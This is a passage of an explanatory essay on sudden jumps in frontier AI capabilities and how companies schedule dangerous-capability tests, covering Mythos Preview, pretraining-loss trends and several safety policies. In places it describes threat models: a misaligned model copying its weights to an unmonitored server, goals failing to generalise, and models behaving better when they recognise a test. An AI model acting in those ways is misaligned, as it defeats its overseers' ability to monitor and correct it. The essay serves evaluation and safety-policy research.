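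The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, because no unsaturated public benchmark measures it and the available data are counts of recorded vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching far harder than before. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a security start-up, reports that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase.

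The fairest available comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier AI tools comes from curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. One library can't settle how large the jump was, especially one with so few easy flaws left.

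Partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. These companies received free credits, so Epoch AI does not treat them as neutral. According to Epoch AI, the practical gain comes mostly after a flaw is found. Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, partly because it can prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. People therefore spend less time checking its reports.

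### Was Mythos Preview a jump in general ability?

The trend in Anthropic's internal index steepened with Mythos Preview, but the industry-wide trend hardly changed. Epoch AI's list has no score for Mythos Preview, but it includes Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's modestly stronger successor. If Mythos Preview had scored as high in April as Fable 5 did in June, it would have been about two and a half months ahead of the industry-wide trend, which is within the normal scatter.

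In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a way to reconcile the two by looking at each company's models separately. OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time, began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup could simply be the delayed benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. This fits the public scores well, though few models set a record for either company, and the similar size of the two speedups doesn't prove that they had the same cause.

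Others think the model's size explains much of the jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz sees no break in trend after accounting for the larger size and the time since the previous model, but considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. dprkay (2026) reanalyzes METR's graph of Anthropic's index in *dprkay's Shortform* and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. With so few models, it is hard to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration.

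A lasting acceleration would be more likely if AI were already speeding up the research. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and credited human researchers, without publishing the details. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview raised their productivity about fourfold, but the company estimates that this less than doubles the pace of overall progress, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd likewise thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

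### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 0.51 if it is 60%. The loss on a whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the losses on its words.

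In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. It measured each model before post-training, using a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the figures with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year, in relative terms, before the breakpoint and by about 17% a year after it.

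The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. After nine months at the new rate, a model would be about four and a half years ahead of the old trend in loss, but nobody would say its abilities were that far ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over that period, the models gained 27 points on the ECI, mostly from post-training and reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

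In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw proposes an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements together and used computing power it already had to train larger models. If so, the decline should slow once the backlog is used up. The timing of METR's breakpoint roughly fits this explanation, which gw offers only as the default unless another proves better.

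The way the loss was measured may explain part of the apparent jump. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which alters the loss unless someone corrects for it. That change came in 2024, so it could distort the early part of the curve but could hardly produce a break in 2026.

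Anthropic has since released its own curve, in which loss also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break matching OpenAI's. In December, METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The evidence so far supports a break in OpenAI's pretraining but not a sevenfold acceleration in its models' capabilities.

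### Forecasts and outcomes

A forecast depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. Epoch AI's line for the older models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Extended to June 2026, it gives a record score of about 144 points. A straight line through the four record-setting reasoning models released by mid-April 2025, using current scores, gives about 164. Fable 5 scored 162.5, slightly below the newer trend and more than 18 points above the older one. However, four models are a thin basis for a forecast, and Epoch AI has revised its scores since April 2025.

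The break in the trend came with reasoning models in 2024, and progress on the broad index has been close to linear since then. A miss that large is therefore not good evidence of a new jump.

Forecasters can underestimate a fast, steady trend like this one in at least two ways. They can average over too long a history. If the true doubling time was 3.5 months, a forecaster who relied on METR's 7-month figure would have predicted a time horizon only a third as long as the actual one after a year. They can also extend percentages in a straight line. Scores on a single benchmark tend to follow the S-curve described earlier, so extending the slow early part produces a forecast that is far too low.

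## Why do jumps worry evaluators and alignment researchers?

Evaluators worry about jumps because developers plan their safeguards assuming they will have time to react, and a jump shortens or removes that time. The rise in ability does no harm by itself, however large it is. Several arguments start from this worry, some of which apply only if the change is sudden, while others apply equally to fast but steady progress.

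### Will weaker abilities appear first?

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, find that safety cases often depend on two premises. One is that a model which fails to show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that testers will see a weaker precursor capability before any model has the dangerous one. A developer that finds no precursor therefore assumes it can safely train a somewhat stronger model and test that one next. The first policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on this assumption openly, and OpenAI's relied on it implicitly.

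*Declare and Justify* (2024), by the same authors, breaks the precursor premise into smaller assumptions. The precursor has to be necessary, so that no model can acquire the dangerous ability without it. The tests have to measure it properly and bring out all of the model's skill. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability has to be wide enough for at least one test to fall inside it. Testers also have to keep track of everything that makes models stronger, including compute, data and algorithms.

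Suppose the precursor appears at 10 units of effective compute and the dangerous ability at 40. A developer whose models go from 8 units to 24 and then to 72 will find the precursor in the second model and can stop before training the third. A developer that goes straight from 8 to 48 will find no precursor in its first model, and its second will already have the dangerous ability. Smaller steps can also fail if the gap is narrower than the developer thought. If the dangerous ability appears at 20 units, the 24-unit model already has it.

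The precursor may also give no warning because both abilities arrive together. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this could happen when a third factor, such as a better elicitation method, causes both. They describe the effect of one such method on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a cybersecurity benchmark. With better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

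Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can currently give a rigorous justification for assuming that precursors come first. Rigorous justification is a demanding standard, and they accept that some sequences are predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. The forecasting studies by Ruan and colleagues and by Snell and colleagues also support the assumption for known skills with graded scores, but not for skills that nobody has thought to measure. Testing snapshots also helps, because it adds measurements between one finished model and the next.

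The importance of precursors depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is misuse by customers, a thorough test of the finished model can still catch a sudden ability in time, because the developer can decide not to release the model. Precursors matter more for theft and loss of control, which can happen before release. A thief can take the weights, and a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could act during training or internal use.

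Another weakness is that a developer and a well-informed reviewer can look at the same models and disagree about whether the warning has come. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the warning did come before the danger, as the premise requires. In a May review of the company's previous risk report, METR (2026) had also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. An indicator set at full automation would then give its warning too late.

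### How long do safeguards take?

Safeguards take time to build, and so do defences outside the company. Someone has to confirm a warning, decide what to do, write new filters or tighten security, and test the result. Software maintainers have to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and their users have to install the fixes.

The time available to prepare depends on how much more effective compute the dangerous ability needs than its precursor, and on how fast effective compute grows. If the dangerous ability needs four times as much and effective compute grows ninefold a year, it arrives ln 4/ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, after the precursor. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, it arrives less than four months after. A hospital that needs six months to replace its old software would be ready in time in the first case but about two months late in the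 second.

This argument applies whenever progress is fast, even if it follows the trend. But a jump is worse than steady progress at the same average rate, because developers and defenders can plan for a steady trend and start work before the warning arrives.

A developer can create lead time by holding a model back. Anthropic gained nine weeks this way between announcing Mythos Preview and putting Fable 5 on general sale. The delay helps only until someone else releases a similar model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Holding a model back also doesn't protect it from theft. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that experts believed determined states could steal the weights of frontier models, so a developer needs strong security before it finishes training a dangerous model.

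### What happens when a model outgrows its tests?

A test distinguishes between models only within a certain range of ability. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, two extra points of ability in the middle of the range raise a model's score from 50% to 88%. The same gain near the top raises it from 98.2% to 99.8%, a difference of less than two questions on a 100-question test, so a tester could easily mistake a large jump for noise.

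METR's measurements already have this problem. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take.

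A saturated test shows the least that a model can do, but it can't show that the model remains below a threshold, which a developer must show to keep its existing safeguards. The developer then has to find a harder test, rely on judgement or treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. Testers can write harder tests, as they did for cyber skills after Mythos Preview appeared, but a test that takes an expert several weeks to complete is slow and expensive to build. For a period after a jump, evaluators may therefore be least able to measure the newest model.

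### Will methods of control still work?

Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers can check their alignment methods only on models that exist, so they have to assume that what works on this year's model will work on next year's. Nate Soares argued against this assumption in 2022, when he was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Thiergart also worked. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems start to work well in domains far from their training but their alignment doesn't carry over to those domains.

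Soares argues that a system that learns to plan and reason well will tend to improve in many domains at once, because these skills are useful almost everywhere and the system gets corrective feedback when it plans or reasons badly. Its goals get no similar correction. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people understood reproduction, they used that knowledge to make contraceptives. Similarly, goals that led to good behaviour in training could lead to very different behaviour once a system has new options. Tests before the turn would not reveal this, and a model that recognises a test may also behave better during it.

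Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, argued for continuous progress in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He reasoned that many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. Somebody will therefore probably build a slightly less capable system that already has large effects before anyone builds an extremely capable one. On this basis, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also rejected the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as evidence for a jump, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas AI developers try to make every generation useful.

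This is slow only by comparison, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Soares and Christiano both expect AI to become much more capable than people and take the danger of misaligned goals seriously. They disagree about whether slightly weaker systems built shortly before the ones that matter most will provide useful evidence about them.

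Progress in measured ability has so far looked more like Christiano's picture. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) noted that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without any very large jumps. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, so progress was faster than before but still fairly smooth. However, smooth progress in test scores doesn't refute Soares's central claim, which is about goals.

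Other researchers think alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Recognising a good result is often easier than producing one, so a model might learn what people want long before it can do much about it. Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side assumes. People can correct a system they watch closely, but a system that learns and acts on its own may reach situations that no one has prepared it for. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. If he is right about the source of the disagreement, a developer should recheck its control methods whenever it gives a model more independence, even if the model's test scores have not changed.

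Steady progress can cause the same practical problem as a sudden jump. Suppose a safety team needs four months to establish how well an oversight method works. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the newest model will have about twice as much when the team finishes as the model it studied. At 81-fold a year, it will have more than four times as much. The team never has results for the current model.

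### Why does internal use matter?

A developer's staff usually start using a model before anyone outside has tested it. Internal use adds little risk of misuse by customers, who don't have the model yet, but Barnett and Thiergart are more concerned that a powerful, misaligned model could bypass the company's security and copy its weights to a server that nobody monitors. A test just before release would come too late to prevent that. Outsiders can also infer less about the internal model from the last one they saw when the jump between them is larger.

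The failure of the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview supports more testing before internal use. But banning internal use until outsiders had finished testing would have delayed the monitoring that revealed the worst behaviour. Giving outsiders earlier access while expanding monitored internal use in stages seems better than either a 24-hour check alone or a ban.

Outsiders' access is limited even when a company invites them. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,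 because that evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

### How could automated research enlarge the jumps?

AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones, so a more capable model can help them build its successor sooner. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

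The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, used this to calculate that AI assistance alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If 80% of a doubling is due to AI in multiplicative terms, the factor is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. As Anthropic's estimates for Mythos Preview illustrated, speeding up progress this much takes a far larger rise in staff productivity.

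At 1.7 times the old speed, the six months between two releases contain about 10 months of progress at the old rate. If the new model speeds up progress further, the next six months contain more. Customers and regulators would then see larger and larger steps between releases, and more progress would occur between tests scheduled by the calendar.

Lifland and colleagues use the estimate to forecast a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give a range of dates:

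| Method | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

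Only the full model includes further acceleration from automation. All the authors now think this point will probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance at 35–65% that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They call for a pause or substantial slowdown because they don't think companies are on course to align such a system.

The forecasts are less independent than the table suggests, because METR's estimate was the largest single influence on them. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public. That is a reason for caution,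 but the small amount of data and its narrow focus on tasks with clear answers seem to be more serious weaknesses.

The group's forecasting record is mixed. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The METR estimate then suggested faster progress than they had expected. Even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. Their predicted dates are very uncertain, but the effect on testing doesn't depend on them. Even a 1.4-fold overall speedup would fit more than eight months of progress into six.

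Evaluators, too, can use AI to write and run tests, which should speed up their work. Barnett and Thiergart doubt this will be enough if people stop taking a meaningful part in AI research, because human evaluators may then no longer know which abilities to test for.

### Does adoption set the pace?

A jump in a model's ability need not cause an equally sudden change in the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as transformative. But they argue that its effects are limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight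 First Amendment Institute.

The researchers take the automation of AI research seriously but think most tests of it measure the wrong thing. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents produced. The results date from July 2026, so they don't cover models released since, and the researchers plan to repeat the trial regularly.

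Company data also suggest that benchmarks overstate performance in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A jump on a benchmark may therefore mean a much smaller jump in what a model can accomplish.

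If Kapoor and colleagues are right, evaluators should put more effort into long, messy tasks and into measuring what happens after people adopt a model. Testing before release would also be only one of several defences. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more emphasis on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A finding that a model can break into hospital systems would then be most useful if hospitals learned of it in time to act.

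This view is persuasive about benefits that depend on institutions, but less so about attacks. A small criminal group can start using a new model the day it is released, without a regulator's approval or a change in anyone's working practices, while its targets may take months to update their software. Slow adoption by defenders leaves them exposed for longer, which makes lead time more important. AI companies also adopt their own models unusually quickly and use them for the research that produces the next ones. Tests of cyberattack skills and research automation therefore need to come early, even if most other effects of AI arrive slowly.

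## When and how often should a model be tested?

Test results go out of date because developers keep improving their models and the tools around them. Companies schedule new tests using three kinds of trigger points: growth in compute, the passing of time, and events such as a new tool or a wider release. The European Union's code of practice also uses trigger points. Each kind misses something, so the safest schedule includes all three and requires a test at whichever comes first.

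A compute trigger requires a new test once effective compute has grown by a set factor since the last one, so tests come sooner when training speeds up. But someone has to estimate effective compute, and in its 2025 policy Anthropic still called how to do this an open research question. The company planned to track it during pretraining, using code, science and other data related to dangerous abilities. An estimate from pretraining leaves out whatever the model gains from post-training and tools.

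Testing at fixed intervals requires no such estimate. It also catches the combined effect of small improvements, such as better prompts, that would not individually justify a new test. Its weakness is that when progress is faster, more of it occurs between tests.

An event trigger requires a test when the developer does something that could suddenly change the risk, such as releasing a model, connecting it to a new tool or letting customers fine-tune it. The developer knows about these events in advance but can't predict when someone outside the company will find a better way to use the model, so scheduled tests are needed as well.

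### How much can change between tests?

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fourfold rise takes 12 ln 4 / ln *g* months. The growth rates below are illustrative. The lowest is close to the estimate quoted earlier for pretraining alone, and the highest is Anthropic's example of progress at double speed.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a fourfold rise | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
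| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 30-fold | 4.9 months | 2.3-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

A company that tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months, whichever comes first, will test every six months if effective compute grows 10-fold a year, and more often if it grows 30-fold. The compute rule starts to trigger tests earlier once growth exceeds 16-fold a year, which is equivalent to fourfold growth every six months. With only the six-month rule, effective compute could grow ninefold between tests at the fastest rate in the table.

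These illustrative figures assume steady growth. To illustrate the effect of a jump, suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months. It would then rise 2.8-fold in the six months between tests. If the next model also brought seven extra months of progress, the rise would be 9.5-fold (2 to the power 13/4). Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws.

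Testing more often gives only limited protection against a jump. With the same jump, the rise between tests is 6.7-fold if tests come every four months, the interval in a Massachusetts proposal, and 4-fold if they come every month. Even a test on the day before the jump would be followed by a 3.4-fold rise. A developer worried about jumps therefore needs a safety margin as well as frequent tests.

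The margin has to cover any capability gains that could occur between one test and the moment new safeguards are working. In the same example, six months between tests, one month to carry them out and a seven-month jump add up to 14 months of progress, or an 11-fold rise. The margin must also cover the time needed to build the safeguards and allow for poor elicitation. If the jump never happens, a developer with this margin may restrict a harmless model for more than a year, which would frustrate biologists and security researchers with good reasons to use it.

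Event triggers can reduce the margin needed. A developer that tests every new model before its staff start using it will discover most jumps at that point, and can hold the model back while preparing. The margin then mainly has to cover what could go wrong before the test, such as theft of the weights, though it also has to cover any capabilities the test fails to bring out.

### Anthropic's first schedule and its margin

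Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. It also set a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. For example, if a dangerous ability appears at 6 units of effective compute and the company has just tested a model at 1 unit, it must test again by 4 units. The ability would then appear after another 1.5-fold rise. If effective compute grows 10-fold a year, the company has about two months to finish the tests and respond, or about six weeks if it grows 30-fold.

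The company struggled to keep to this. In an October 2024 review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that its latest tests had finished three days late. Some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so the company relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

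The delay was trivial, but the missing buffer was more serious because without it Anthropic could not show that its testing schedule left a large enough safety margin in that domain.

Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger, lengthened the time trigger from three months to six, and dropped the sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic had found that the three-month deadline led teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. At 10-fold annual growth, the longer interval allows a 3.2-fold rise between tests, up from 1.8-fold.

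The revised rule had two stages. Staff first ran a quick check to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full assessment. A model qualified if its effective compute on relevant tests was at least four times as high, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It then received a full assessment, ideally within about a month. If effective compute grew 10-fold a year, a fourfold rise would become almost fivefold in that month.

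Instead of using a fixed buffer, Anthropic allowed for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to a model, and informally forecast the model's scores in the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step. For example, if a threefold step would make the model dangerous, the company could stop at a twofold one. But this requires knowing roughly how far away the threshold is, which the company had just said it couldn't estimate with confidence. Sensibly, if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

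### From test deadlines to report deadlines

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, sets deadlines for publication instead. Version 3.4, from July, was still the current text on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic presents its test results, describes its safeguards and judges the overall risk. Each report covers all publicly released models, as well as any model in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is always included.

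Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. With reports six months apart, the public could be relying on information that is seven months old.

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model that it judges to be significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one when it internally uses a model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of any model it has already analysed publicly, and in that case it has 30 days to do so.

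These rules depend heavily on the company's judgement. They don't put a number on "significantly", whereas the earlier trigger was a fourfold rise. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the model, which may be some time after staff start using it. The internal trigger also leaves out biological and chemical weapons. This omission is easier to defend because the main danger from those weapons comes from outside users, but anyone who stole the model's weights would gain the same ability.

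The reports have already revealed things that tests at release would not. Anthropic published the first in February 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5. Staff were already using the stronger one heavily, and Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Without the report, outsiders would have known little about how far the company's internal models had advanced.

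The August report also disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Regular reporting revealed the problem, but only after most of a year, and no test of the model's abilities would have found it.

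### Why Anthropic changed the policy, and what critics object to

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) said that thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Frequent testing can't solve this problem if the most informative test takes longer than the interval between models.

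Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused alone to meet its own safety requirements, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development. It was also impossible for one company to reach the strongest security standard Anthropic had considered, which was meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed. An extra report is a much smaller burden, so the new policy should make it easier for the company to answer honestly. The new policy also requires less of the company when a model has crossed a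 threshold.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause. They became more positive after studying the new reports, which cover internal models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. They still worry that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work and that other companies may weaken their promises without becoming more open. The current policy requires outside review of a report when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. It also requires outside review, which may be private, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, requests it.

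Other critics focus on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had expected this reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't follow. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of his post, one reader recalls employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

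There are strong reasons to admit uncertainty about thresholds, but they don't explain why the policy needed to drop its numerical trigger for testing. A fourfold rise in effective compute meant only that the company had to reassess the model, not that the model was dangerous, and the same trigger could have worked just as well under the new system of reports. Losing it matters more if abilities can jump. In 2024 Anthropic had accepted rough margins because progress looked smooth. But the August report lists, as a limitation of its misalignment analysis, that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

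### What other companies promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes other developers' rules as they stood in December 2025. The table lists them alongside the three versions of Anthropic's rules.

| Policy | Time | Growth in compute or ability | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every three months | Fourfold effective compute | None fixed |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Six months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold effective compute | At the discretion of the officer in charge |
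| Anthropic, 2026 | Report every three to six months | Model judged significantly more capable or risky | Public release or internal use of such a model |
| Naver | Every three months | Sixfold performance | None fixed |
| Microsoft | At least every six months | Signs of frontier capability | During and after pretraining, and before deployment |
| OpenAI | None fixed | Unexpectedly large gains from an update | New frontier models, major internal agents, changes such as allowing fine-tuning |
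| Google DeepMind | None fixed | Meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance | First external deployment of a frontier model |

Microsoft's system, like Anthropic's in 2024, has two stages. A quick assessment looks for leading indicators of dangerous abilities, and any model that shows frontier capability gets a deeper one. Microsoft defines frontier capability as a "significant jump" in performance. This concentrates expensive tests on the models most likely to need them, but whether testers detect a jump depends on which earlier model they use for comparison. If they compare each version only with the one before, ten updates that each improve performance by 5% add up to a 63% gain without a significant jump at any step. Anthropic's 2024 rule avoided this by comparing each model with the last one to receive a full assessment.

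OpenAI's policy ties testing to events. It covers a new or updated system that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. It also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially extend what the company's systems can do, and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI has to measure an update to find out whether its gains are unexpectedly large, so the rule for smaller updates works only if the company already runs some tests on every update.

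Google DeepMind's rule is to run automated benchmarks on candidate versions of a model, for example at the end of a pretraining or post-training run, and to carry out a further risk assessment if the results show a material increase. It continues this process until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. However, the first full assessment is tied to external deployment, so the rule gives less assurance about a model that stays inside the company.

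Naver, a South Korean internet company, has the clearest rule still in force among those in the table. It aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance, as indicated by the amount of computing, has grown sixfold. The three-month deadline will nearly always come first, because growth would have to exceed 1,296-fold a year (6 to the fourth power) to reach sixfold sooner.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic received 100% on how often a company must test, because no other policy set both a time and a compute interval. It has since replaced the rule that earned this score. Naver received 90%, and seven of the 12 received 10% or less. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more often than it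 promises.

### Would the tests notice?

A strict schedule is of little use if the tests miss the dangerous ability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that testers can order their tests along it. In the model, an AI system always fails tests above its true level, but it may pass or fail tests below that level. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which the system passes a test, so it can be too low but never too high.

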